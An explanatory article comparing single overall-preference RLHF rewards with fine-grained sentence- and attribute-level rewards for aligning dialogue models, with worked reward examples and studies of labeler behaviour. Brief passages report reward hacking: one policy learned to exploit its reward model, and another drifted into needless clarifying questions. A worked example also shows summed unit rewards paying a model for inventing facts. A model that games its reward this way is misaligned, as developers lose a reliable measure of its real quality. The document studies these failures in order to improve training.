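# Fine-grained rewards versus RLHF for aligning dialogue models with human behaviour

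## How dialogue models are rewarded, and what "human behaviour" means

A dialogue model is a computer program that writes one side of a conversation with a person. Nearly all current ones are large language models, which are neural networks first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text. A model with only this training often continues a question instead of answering it, so developers train it further. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the main methods for doing this. People judge the model's replies, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the dialogue model then learns to write replies that the second model scores highly.

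In standard RLHF, a person compares whole replies and marks which is better, without noting which sentence made it better or in what respect. Some researchers collect more detail, such as marks on single sentences or separate scores for accuracy and warmth. Many of these finer methods still apply reinforcement learning to human feedback, so they are also forms of RLHF, and the dispute is over how much detail the reward should include.

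Aligning a model with human behaviour can mean training it to behave in ways people approve of or to converse the way people do. A reward that serves one goal can work against the other.

### The standard pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that later work mostly copies or departs from. The OpenAI team started with the language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts (the texts a model has to respond to). This produced a starting model that could at least follow a request.

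For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine sampled replies from best to worst. Ranking is an efficient way to gather comparisons, since four replies give six pairs and nine give 36. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and a reply together.

The last stage needs no human judgements. The model being trained, called the policy, writes replies to about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scores each reply, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. This is overall-preference RLHF, in which each reply gets a single score for its overall quality. In the team's own evaluation, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to that of the same-size GPT-3 model 85% of the time.

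In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) illustrates differences of style with a message from someone who is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Suppose the policy produces two replies. The long one reads: "I'm sorry, the night before is always the worst part. Run through the slides once, out loud, and pick two points you want people to remember. Research shows that 90% of audiences never notice nerves. Then stop and get some sleep." The short one reads: "Oh no. What's it on?" The model made up the statistic in the long reply.

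To turn a labeler's choice between such replies into scores, RLHF normally uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

If the long reply scores 1.2 and the short one 0.4, the difference is 0.8. The reward model then predicts that 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 69%, of judgements will favour the long reply. Training fits the scores to the labelers' choices by penalising each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.37 if the labeler picked the long reply and 1.17 if they picked the short one, in which case training adjusts the scores more.

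The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that their contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The usual training also discards how strongly the labeler felt. Lambert describes how labelers often answer on a scale from "much better" to "much worse", which developers commonly reduce to a win or loss.

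These labels are noisy. In the InstructGPT project, two labelers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and the reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 69.6%, for labelers whose judgements were not used in training. A reward model of this kind predicts people's choices about as well as they predict each other's, but it still gets more than a quarter of them wrong.

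A policy that chases such a score too hard will find replies that score well and are bad. Over-optimisation is the name for this: the measured reward keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving. The standard defence is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. At each token the training subtracts

β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

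from the reward, where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.02, a 50-token reply whose every token has become 20% more probable than it was at the start loses about 0.18 from its score. A policy can still move away from its starting model, but it has to earn the distance in reward.

Two algorithms dominate the literature on this last stage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than a learned estimate predicted and lowers the probability of tokens that led to less. It also removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set ratio in one round of updates, so that a single reply that happened to score well cannot move the policy far.

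*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy on the labelers' pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Training raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. The formula compares both probabilities with the starting model's, which builds in the KL penalty.

In their standard forms, the two methods learn from the same comparisons of whole replies, so choosing between them does not change how detailed the human judgement is.

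### Three choices inside the word "fine-grained"

A fine-grained reward applies to parts of a reply or conversation, to separate qualities, or to both. These two choices are independent, and discussions often mix in a third that has nothing to do with how fine-grained the reward is.

A reward can be made more fine-grained by applying it to a smaller unit, from a whole session down to a turn (one speaker's contribution), a sentence or a token. It can also cover more attributes, which are qualities judged separately, such as factual accuracy or warmth. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) refined both at once in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, but a developer can easily refine only one. For example, scoring a whole reply on five attributes gives detail about its quality but doesn't show which parts earned each score, while scoring every sentence for toxicity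 shows where the toxicity is but measures no other attribute.

The remaining choice is where the reward comes from. People can rate or compare replies explicitly, or click a thumbs-up. They also reveal their opinions without meaning to rate anything. Lambert lists regenerating an answer, closing the tab and writing an angry message as signs of what a user thought of the previous reply. The reward can also come from a judge model, a language model that scores or compares replies in place of a person. Judge models are cheap enough to apply to every sentence, which is why they are often used for fine-grained rewards. They can also give a reply a single overall score, and people can provide fine-grained feedback by marking up each clause.

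| Signal | Where the reward falls | Attributes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A labeler picks the better of two replies | Turn | One (overall quality) | Explicit comparison |
| A user rates the conversation after it ends | Session | One (overall quality) | Explicit rating |
| A user regenerates a reply | Turn | One, unnamed | Reaction |
| An annotator marks false sentences and irrelevant ones | Sentence | Two | Explicit labels |
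| A judge model scores a reply for accuracy, warmth and clarity | Turn | Three | Judge model |

Whether the labeler's comparison in the top row counts as coarse depends on which other rewards it is set against. In a conversation where the model gives ten replies of four sentences each, a session score is one rating for the whole conversation. Comparing each reply with an alternative yields ten judgements, which looks fine-grained next to the session score. It looks coarse next to marking every sentence, which yields 40 judgements, or marking every sentence for three attributes, which yields 120. So a paper on long conversations may fairly present a per-turn reward as the detailed option, while a paper on single long answers may fairly treat the same reward as the crude baseline. Results from the two kinds of study therefore can't be combined into a single finding about whether "fine-grained"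 rewards work.

Standard RLHF also tends to focus on single turns for a practical reason. Lambert explains that the usual set-up treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode. The prompt can include the earlier conversation, but the reward does not account for what the person writes next. Labelers, too, normally judge only the last reply of a conversation. Some projects collect a preference at every turn, continuing each time from the reply the labeler chose. Training then splits the conversation into separate prompts and rewards each reply without considering how it affected later turns.

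### One reply, scored both ways

Under the overall scheme, the long reply about the presentation has a score of 1.2, which PPO places on the final token. PPO judges each token by the reward that arrives from that point on, so the same 1.2 counts towards every token in the reply. Working out which words, sentences or turns earned a reward is known as credit assignment. PPO subtracts an estimate of the reward it expected at each point, and after many thousands of replies that estimate can start to distinguish good passages from bad. But in this one reply, the reward supports the false statistic as much as the advice to rehearse.

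Now suppose an annotator marks each sentence for usefulness, accuracy and warmth. The marks below are invented, as were the overall scores.

| Sentence in the long reply | Useful | Accurate | Warm | Total | Reward from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry, the night before is the worst | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Rehearse once, pick two points | +0.6 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| 90% of audiences never notice | 0 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
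| Stop and get some sleep | +0.2 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The reply's total reward is still positive, at 0.8, but the remaining reward is now negative for the sentence with the statistic and positive for the other three. Training on these numbers makes the policy less likely to invent research and more likely to produce the rest of the reply, from the first example onward. The advice to rehearse earned 0.6 but is credited with only 0.3 in the last column, because the credit for its tokens also includes the penalty for the false sentence that follows.

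Fine-grained rewards also require someone to choose the attributes and decide how much each one weighs. If the short reply gets +0.3 for warmth and +0.1 for usefulness, its total is 0.4, and with equal weights the long reply wins, 0.8 to 0.4. If accuracy counts double, the long reply drops to 0.0 and the short one wins. A labeler who compares whole replies makes that trade-off in a few seconds without stating it, and may make it well, whereas under the fine-grained scheme the developer has to set it as a number.

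### New judgements and divided ones

There are two ways to produce a table like the one above. An annotator can read and mark each sentence, or a developer can use computation to divide the existing overall score among the sentences. The second method, called reward splitting, can produce a table that looks identical, but it adds no new human judgement of the individual sentences.

The crudest method divides the score evenly, giving each of the four sentences 0.3 out of the 1.2. A better method runs the reward model after each sentence and credits that sentence with the change in score, as Wu and colleagues did with an existing toxicity scorer. If the reward model gives 0.3 after the first sentence, 0.7 after the second, 1.1 after the third and 1.2 at the end, the sentences receive 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The false statistic then receives the same reward as the good advice. That can easily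 happen if the labelers, who had no time to check figures, tended to choose replies that sounded well informed. The method correctly identifies which sentences raised the score, but no way of dividing the score can fix its error about accuracy.

The same distinction is clear in training for mathematical reasoning. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from a single label for each solution: 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong. Training copies that label onto every token, and the trained model makes a prediction at every token. Process reward models learn from a separate label for each step of the working, typically −1, 0 or +1. If a solution reaches the right answer despite a mistaken step, the outcome model's training labels that step 1 too. The outcome model's output is finer-grained than the process model's, but it is based on far less information about the steps.

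Splitting the reward can still be useful. It needs no annotation, and a reward placed close to the words that earned it leaves the algorithm less to infer from thousands of noisy examples. If a study finds that splitting helps, it shows that credit assignment was a bottleneck. Finding out whether people's sentence-level judgements are worth paying for requires a study that collects them.

Judge models fall between the two. A judge model that marks each sentence produces a new verdict on that sentence, sometimes a good one, but the verdict is a machine's estimate of what a person would have said. Its value depends on how closely it matches people's judgments, and Lambert reports that language models used as judges tend to score lower than purpose-built reward models on reward-model benchmarks. By contrast, a user's irritated answer to the sixth reply in a conversation is new human information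 about that reply, even though nobody was asked to label it.

### Approval and likeness

The labelers in all these schemes answer some version of "which reply is better?" Their answers measure human approval, meaning what people prefer or rate highly in a model's replies. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligned the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves. The contractors had usually not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. Only 8.4% of the prompts were chat, while the largest category, at 45.6%, was requests to generate text.

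Human-likeness is a different target, which is how closely a model's behaviour in conversation resembles people's, including how long its turns are, when it asks a question back and how much it leaves unsaid. The natural way to measure it is to compare the model's replies with what people write in the same situation. A reply can score well on that comparison without pleasing users, because people get bored, dodge questions and change the subject, and few users want a model that does the same.

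A labeler who has to choose the better of the two replies about the presentation will probably take the long one, which sympathises and gives usable advice, so a policy trained for approval should learn to write replies like it. A friend answering by text would be more likely to send something close to the short reply, which is quick, shows concern, and asks what the presentation is about before offering any help. A policy trained for likeness should learn to write that kind of reply instead.

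Ending the episode after one turn probably widens the gap. Asking "What's it on?" helps only once the person has answered and the advice can fit the actual talk. A labeler may foresee that and give credit for it, but has to compare the question with a complete answer.

Either target can be trained with either kind of reward. A developer can ask labelers which of two replies sounds more like something a person would write, and train on that single overall choice. Or labelers can mark individual sentences for how human they sound, in which case the research claim in the long reply would probably get a minus, since friends seldom cite studies to each other. However, that reply's most obvious departure from ordinary conversation is its length, which is a property of the whole turn rather than of any single sentence.

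## The case for one overall judgement

A labeler who chooses between the two replies about the presentation reacts to everything in them at once, including their length, their opening words and whether the advice suits someone who is panicking. The argument for training on that single choice has three premises. People recognise a good reply more easily than they can list what makes it good. Their choice reflects qualities that nobody thought to list, as well as how qualities work together. Any list also needs weights, which somebody has to choose. If these premises are right, a developer who scores attributes separately may lose information that the overall choice contains.

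The argument also assumes that the reply people choose is the better one, which is its weakest point. Nearly all the evidence comes from studies that ask people which reply they prefer, rather than which one sounds more like a person.

### Judging without a list

Psychologists have long found that people have limited insight into their own judgements. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reviews this research. The weights people say they gave to different considerations only partly match the weights researchers recover from their actual judgements, and people's explanations often describe what plausibly should have mattered.

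Chen and colleagues looked for the same gap in PRISM, a dataset from late 2023. For PRISM, 1,396 people said how important seven attributes were to them and then scored 29,347 replies from 21 language models. The team computed a rough measure of each attribute from the text of the replies, such as a count of cautionary phrases for safety. On average, people who called an attribute important did not reward it detectably more in their scores than other people did.

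The measures were part of the problem. The number of cautionary phrases, for instance, had almost no relation to how safe people thought a reply was. When the team instead used other participants' opinions of each model, stated priorities did match the scores. People who ranked an attribute high gave relatively high scores to models that others had found strong on it. So people can name the qualities they care about, but it is hard to tell from this which features of a text make it seem to have those qualities. Some concrete requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

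The survey also left out reply length, the feature most strongly linked to the scores. Among replies to the same prompt, a reply one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, while a reply one standard deviation more relevant to the prompt scored 3.69 points higher. Five features missing from the survey, including length, list formatting and refusal phrases, explained at least as much of the variation in scores as the seven measures built for the survey's attributes.

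How much a quality matters also depends on the request. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where users compare replies from two anonymous models. A judge model scored every reply's accuracy from 0 to 10. Voters penalised an inaccuracy 42% less when the prompt was one standard deviation closer to the kind where long, heavily formatted answers win. People comparing two replies make such adjustments without instructions, but a reward with fixed weights does not.

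There is less evidence that qualities affect one another. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested whether pairs of formatting features, such as bold text and headings, had a joint effect on votes in a French arena. None of the ten pairs did once they corrected for the number of tests.

### Whose weights?

Counting accuracy double made the short reply about the presentation beat the long one, so a developer's choice of weights can decide what the policy learns. People disagree about what the weights should be. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of Arena users give accuracy no weight, while a user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. The 16% figure depends partly on their assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate answers.

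Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, give an idea of how much poorly chosen weights can reduce agreement with human ratings. They tested voice assistants on 40 tasks and collected 776 ratings from people who had just talked to one for ten minutes. An equally weighted average of the 40 task scores correlated at 0.85 with people's satisfaction. Weights fitted to the human ratings, on a small set of well-chosen test items, raised the correlation to 0.98. The human comparison covered only seven models, so neither figure is precise. Users also complained about verbosity and robotic speech, which the benchmarks did not emphasise.

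When labelers make one overall judgement, the developer doesn't have to guess how much each quality should count, but the labelers still weigh those qualities implicitly. The reward model learns a blend of their weights, which nobody has written down or approved. A user who cares twice as much about accuracy as the average labeler still gets a policy trained for the average labeler.

### Ratings and choices on the same replies

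To test whether the form of the judgement matters, researchers need both ratings and preferences for the same replies. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. For each prompt, annotators rated two replies on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better reply, with no option to declare a tie, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. Three to five people labelled most pairs.

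The two kinds of label were mostly consistent, with preference correlating at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But where two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The comparisons evidently captured differences that the ratings missed, although a scale with more than five points might have captured some of them.

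Annotators often disagreed about which reply was better and by how much. Their agreement was 0.489 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements for each pair, then dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three differed widely. They also dropped pairs whose average judgement was close to zero, meaning neither reply was clearly preferred. Agreement on the remaining 7,118 pairs was 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the earlier helpfulness ratings. A reward model trained on the cleaned data therefore learns only from pairs where people can tell which reply is better.

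The team then trained reward models from the same starting model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. A reward model passes an item if it scores the better reply higher.

| Labels used in training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
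| Preferences, stronger ones counting more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

Models trained on ratings and on preferences performed about equally well once the preference model used the strength of each judgement. Training on both worked better than training on either alone, which Wang and colleagues attribute to complementary information in the two sets of labels. They trained a model first on helpfulness ratings and then on preferences. Exaggerating the change made by the second stage brought its score to 94.1, the highest on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time.

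Helpfulness is close to an overall judgement, so most of this comparison is between one overall signal and another. For judging whether rating several attributes helps, the relevant RewardBench scores are 92.4 for five attributes and 93.0 for helpfulness alone. Wang and colleagues point out that a single rating also avoids conflicts between attributes and the need to weight them. But the gap in scores is small, and RewardBench tests choices between whole replies, which suits a model trained on an overall signal.

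Results from training on written reasons fit the premise that people judge better than they explain. A model trained to write out the annotators' reasons before naming the preferred response scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for the same kind of model trained to name only the preferred response. The reasons were free-form and the dataset was small, so Wang and colleagues caution that more structured explanations might do better.

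### Nine attributes and one factor

In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection published results using a longer list of criteria in its *Beam Model Technical Report*. Annotators rated replies on five-point scales for safety, correctness, constraint following, intent understanding, coverage, proactivity, focus, clarity and tone. They also said whether they preferred each reply to an anchor, a reply used as a fixed point of comparison. Five people labelled each pair, and Reflection averaged the labels of the three who agreed most. It collected new labels every two weeks on 200 to 300 prompts, with replies from the latest versions of its Beam model and from comparable outside models.

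Reflection then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations among many measured ones. With a single factor and standardised ratings, the model is

rating on an attribute = loading × factor + remainder

where the loading says how closely that attribute follows the factor. If clarity had a loading of 0.8 and focus one of 0.7, the model would predict a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between them. One factor is enough when such products match all the correlations well.

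In Beam's data, a single "quality" factor dominated. It correlated at 0.95 with overall preference, so it accounts for about 90% of the variation in preference (0.95² ≈ 0.90). This supports overall-preference RLHF, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that one number per reply can explain people's choices.

The labels also showed that fixed weights can quickly go out of date. Coverage had the largest influence on preference while Beam was weak, but as it improved, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more. A developer who set the weights from the early batches would have kept rewarding coverage after people had begun to prefer focused replies.

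Even so, Reflection gave its judge model a nine-attribute rubric. It needed the judge to compare replies automatically, so it tried many versions of the judge's instructions, progressively improving agreement with human choices. The winning version listed all nine attributes and, according to Reflection, "clears the human inter-rater agreement ceiling", meaning the judge matched human labels better than people matched each other. Reflection's account of this search does not give the agreement rates, so it is hard to tell how high that ceiling was.

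The rubric is a checklist for reaching one verdict. During reinforcement learning, a reward model used it to compare the policy's reply with an anchor and returned one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. Reflection also tried scoring each reply on its own, but the scores fell within about a quarter of the available range, so the differences between them gave training little signal.

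In the first version of this training, the policy's results in Reflection's own tests improved briefly, then fell sharply because the policy had learned to exploit the reward model. A second version soon stopped improving. The final version worked. Reflection's automatic judge predicted that Beam would beat the rival model GLM-5.2 in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred it in 56.3%. This is strong evidence that a single verdict can track human approval if developers keep checking it against human preferences. However, the training prompts included only the first user turn of each conversation, so the result applies only to approval of single replies.

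### What a single factor can hide

A factor analysis describes how ratings vary across typical replies, and a serious fault can be too rare to affect it. Suppose that correctness matches overall quality perfectly, except that one reply in a hundred contains a falsehood that lowers its correctness by three points and affects no other rating. If quality has a standard deviation of one point, the falsehoods add only 0.01 × 0.99 × 3² = 0.09 to the variance of correctness, which would otherwise be 1. Correctness still correlates with quality at 1/√1.09, or 0.96. The analysis would show one dominant factor, and a reward based on that factor would miss all the falsehoods.

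In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found something similar in real outputs. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 outputs for overall quality, while another marked ten types of error. Four types, including harmful content, had no measurable influence on the overall scores. These were also the rarest, occurring in under 1% of outputs. Harmful replies were probably too rare for their effect to show up in the scores, so this result isn't evidence that people don't mind them.

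A quality can also have little effect on the overall score because nearly every reply has it. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) reports ratings of AI-written feedback for students in which clarity correlated only 0.10 with the total score, mainly because almost all the text was fluent. Clarity would still matter a great deal if training began to damage it.

Some of Beam's single factor may come from the raters themselves. Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers rate some outputs that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. A bad first impression seems to have lowered their other ratings. If Beam's annotators did the same, their nine ratings would be correlated even where the qualities were not. This weakens the claim that quality is one-dimensional,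 but it is also a problem for fine-grained rewards, because attribute labels collected this way may largely repeat the overall impression.

The number of factors also depends on what people rate. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) reports four factors for machine translations: precision, complexity, grammaticality and transparency. Even when ratings share a strong common factor, people can still care about the remaining differences. In PRISM, the models' reputations on the seven attributes correlated at 0.92 on average. Chen and colleagues removed what the attributes had in common and found that people still gave higher scores to models that were relatively strong on the attributes they valued.

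### What people's choices reward

Hosking and colleagues also measured how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresenting information in the prompt lowered it much less.

To see why, they instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and themselves checked a sample of the outputs. Crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors in the assertive replies, and assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores. The models date from 2023, but the experiment still matters because it varied tone deliberately, while most later studies only observe which features correlate with winning. It is not a simple argument for attribute labels, though, because the crowdworkers who missed these errors had been asked specifically about factual errors. Asking about accuracy does little good if people lack the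 time or means to check.

Recent votes give a somewhat better picture. Fradkin and colleagues found that accuracy influenced Arena votes more than any other attribute, but mostly because voters rejected inaccurate replies. An average voter would choose a reply that scores 7 for accuracy over one that scores 3 in 73% of cases, but would choose a perfectly accurate reply over one that scores 7 in only 57%. A reply one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one wins 60% of the time, so between two fairly accurate replies, extra length can count for more than getting every detail right. Errors in the judge model's accuracy scores could make accuracy look less important than it is, but only large errors could change this pattern at the top of the scale.

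By the same estimates, tentative hedging would slightly reduce a reply's chance of winning, from 50% to about 47.5%. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) finds a similar pattern in Arena votes, on a scale where positive numbers mark traits that voters favoured. Structured formatting scores 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confident statements 0.10. Acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scores −0.05, being more concise −0.09 and ending with a follow-up question −0.03. The reply "Oh no. What's it on?" is concise and ends with a follow-up question, so it has two of the traits with negative scores. Chen and colleagues also note from earlier research that people tend to prefer replies that agree with them.

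These patterns are not necessarily biases. A reply may be longer because it is more complete, and headings can make an answer easier to use. PRISM participants judged longer replies more factual and informative. The median reply was only 57 words, so the longer ones may well have contained more information.

Zilinskas and colleagues tried to separate style from ability using 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, compared with 8.3% for length and 16.8% for varied vocabulary. The length effect corresponds to a rise from a 50% to a 52% chance of winning, far below the 60% in the Arena study, although the two studies measured length differently and adjusted for different features.

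Adjusting for style moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. If style were only a distraction, the adjusted ranking should agree better with outside benchmarks of ability, but the comparison did not show that it does. Some of what voters reward as style may be real quality, or the benchmarks may leave out things that make a reply good to read. Bold text had a much weaker link with winning in conversations of several turns, but users choose whether to continue, so the longer conversations may differ in other ways.

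Reflection subtracted a penalty proportional to the length of the final answer, because Beam's reward model preferred longer ones. Some of Beam's training tasks required it to question a simulated user, and it began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations. The overall reward had failed to remove this fault, so Reflection added a grader that lowered the reward for unnecessary content, including such questions. It added another for replies that asked for clarification instead of answering or refused without good reason. It weighted each type of fault by how reliably the grader's flags matched human labels.

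The needless questions became less common. The same graders would probably mark down "Oh no. What's it on?", so a correction that human graders approve of can make the policy less like a friend answering by text.

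## The case for marking which parts are wrong and why

An annotator comparing the two replies about the presentation may notice that the statistic in the long one looks made up and still choose it, because the rest is useful. The reward model then learns only that the long reply was preferred. With fine-grained rewards, the annotator could mark the false sentence and label it "factual error", so the training data would record where the fault is and what kind it is. Supporters also argue that people agree more readily about specific faults than about overall quality, and that marking adds little work because annotators have to read the whole reply anyway.

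Marking the faults in a reply helps only if annotators can find them, and the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed more faults when replies were assertive. Wu and colleagues, whose Fine-Grained RLHF is the usual starting point for later work, gave their annotators source passages to check each sentence against.

### Three kinds of error

The main task in their experiment was to use a few Wikipedia passages to answer ambiguous factual questions, such as when the Rams went to St Louis. The team first trained T5-large, a small language model by current standards, to imitate 1,000 human-written answers. The model then answered about 2,850 more training questions, and 15 workers who had passed a qualifying task marked the errors in its answers.

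The workers marked any text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and any claim that the passages contradicted or did not support. They also recorded whether the answer left out information from the passages, and wrote a corrected version. Two workers seldom marked exactly the same words, but they usually agreed about larger units. They agreed on whether a sub-sentence (the text between commas or semicolons) had a relevance error in 83% of cases, on whether a sentence had a factual error in 92%, and on whether a whole answer was complete in 85%. The team used these units for its rewards. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Workers called 75% of answers incomplete, and two people guessing at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time.

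Each error type has its own reward model. The relevance model takes the question and answer as input and predicts whether each sub-sentence has an error, giving +1 for "no error" and −1 for "error". The factual model does the same for each sentence, with the passages as additional input. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score and is trained on pairs of answers using the Bradley-Terry formula. To rank the answers without having people compare them, the team sampled four answers to each question, identified the passage sentences each one drew on, and measured how well those sentences matched the ones behind the corrected version.

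For comparison, the same workers picked the answer in each pair that was better overall, and the team trained an ordinary preference reward model on their choices.

| Reward model | Unit it judges | Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Sub-sentence | 15,438 marked or unmarked sub-sentences | 69.6% |
| Facts | Sentence | 5,011 marked or unmarked sentences | 77.8% |
| Completeness | Pair of answers | 6,821 computed pairs | 70.9% |
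| Overall preference | Pair of answers | 14,981 human choices | 57.2% |

Wu and colleagues take the low figure for overall preference as evidence that overall judgements of long answers are more ambiguous and subjective. But the four figures measure performance on different tasks. In the factual training data, 68% of sentences had no error, so a model that never predicted an error would score 68% on that data. The completeness and preference models do face the same kind of choice, but a fixed computation produced the completeness pairs, and a model can learn a consistent rule more easily than the choices of people who disagree. The preference model was also weak by RLHF standards. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of their labelers' choices. Wu and colleagues' workers compared several answers from one small model, and those answers may have differed too little to rank reliably.

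A more accurate reward model also doesn't guarantee a better policy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reused this dataset to train T5 models of three sizes with reward models of varying accuracy. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies. This result is tentative because the team graded the policies with reward models that are wrong 22% to 30% of the time, but it is a reason to judge the method by its policies rather than by the table above.

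### How the rewards combine

During PPO training, each reward model's score goes to the last token of the unit it judged. The reward at token t is

r(t) = Σₖ wₖ × Rₖ(unit ending at t) − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

where Rₖ is the score from reward model k and wₖ is its weight. A reward model contributes only at tokens where one of its units ends. The last term is the KL penalty. In the main experiment the weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

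Suppose a policy gives the panicking presenter this two-sentence reply: "Run through the slides once tonight, then pick two points you want people to remember. Research shows that 90% of audiences never notice nerves." The reward models label every part relevant, correctly label the second sentence false, and give the reply 0.2 for completeness. The rewards below leave out the KL penalty.

| Token | Relevance (× 0.3) | Facts (× 0.5) | Completeness (× 0.3) | Total | Reward from here on |
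|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tonight," | +0.3 | | | +0.30 | +0.96 |
| "remember." | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.80 | +0.66 |
| "nerves." | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

The false claim gets only a small negative reward, because the sentence is on topic and earns 0.3 for relevance. If the policy had written "Research shows that 90% of audiences never notice nerves, so yours won't show", the comma would create a second relevant sub-sentence worth another 0.3, and the false sentence would earn +0.16. A true sentence would earn +1.16, so training would still favour the truth where the policy knows it. Where the policy doesn't know it, inventing something would earn more reward than stopping. A reward that adds up scores for separate units depends on where the units begin and end, whereas a comma would hardly sway a labeler comparing whole replies.

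### Results against an overall preference

Workers marked the errors in answers to 200 test questions. The policy trained with fine-grained rewards made fewer factual and relevance errors than the policy trained on overall preferences. Preference training had reduced factual errors compared with the starting model, but made the answers more irrelevant or repetitive. Workers preferred the fine-grained policy's answer for completeness in 19.5% of cases and the preference-trained policy's answer in 9.5%, and the rest were ties.

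Workers also compared the answers on overall quality, rating the fine-grained policy better in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and equal in 45%. Across 200 questions, that is 61 wins and 49 losses. If the two policies were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Although the fine-grained rewards reduced the faults they targeted, the evidence that people preferred the resulting answers is therefore weak. Overall ratings may be too coarse to reflect the removal of a few errors, or these errors may matter less to people than the annotation scheme implies.

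A second experiment produced a larger difference. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, using an existing toxicity scorer for both rewards. One reward was based on the score of the finished text, and the other on how much each sentence changed the score. The most toxic of four continuations per prompt scored 0.081 on average with sentence rewards, 0.130 with the overall reward and 0.192 before training. Sentence rewards also kept the text closer to GPT-2's original fluency.

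The sentence rewards sum to the overall reward, apart from a constant, so this comparison tests splitting a reward across sentences rather than human judgements of each sentence. The two versions also used different KL penalties (β = 0.1 for sentence rewards and 0.3 for the overall reward). The team chose these values to give similar fluency, but the lower penalty left the sentence-rewarded policy freer to move away from GPT-2.

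One task was to continue a prompt for at most 48 tokens, and the other was to answer a question from passages that contained the answer, so neither was a conversation. GPT-2 and T5 are also far weaker than current chat models and make errors that a stronger model would avoid without special training.

### Changing the weights

Separate rewards let a developer adjust the policy's behaviour by changing a weight. Wu and colleagues kept the weights for facts and completeness fixed and trained with three different weights for relevance. The quality figures below come from their reward models.

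| Relevance weight | Average length | Sub-sentences without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

A higher weight on relevance produced shorter answers with more factual errors and omissions. Wu and colleagues present this as a way to suit different users, since some want a brief answer and others want the background. But they did not use human judgements to decide which version was best. They chose a weight of 0.3 because it let all three rewards rise during training.

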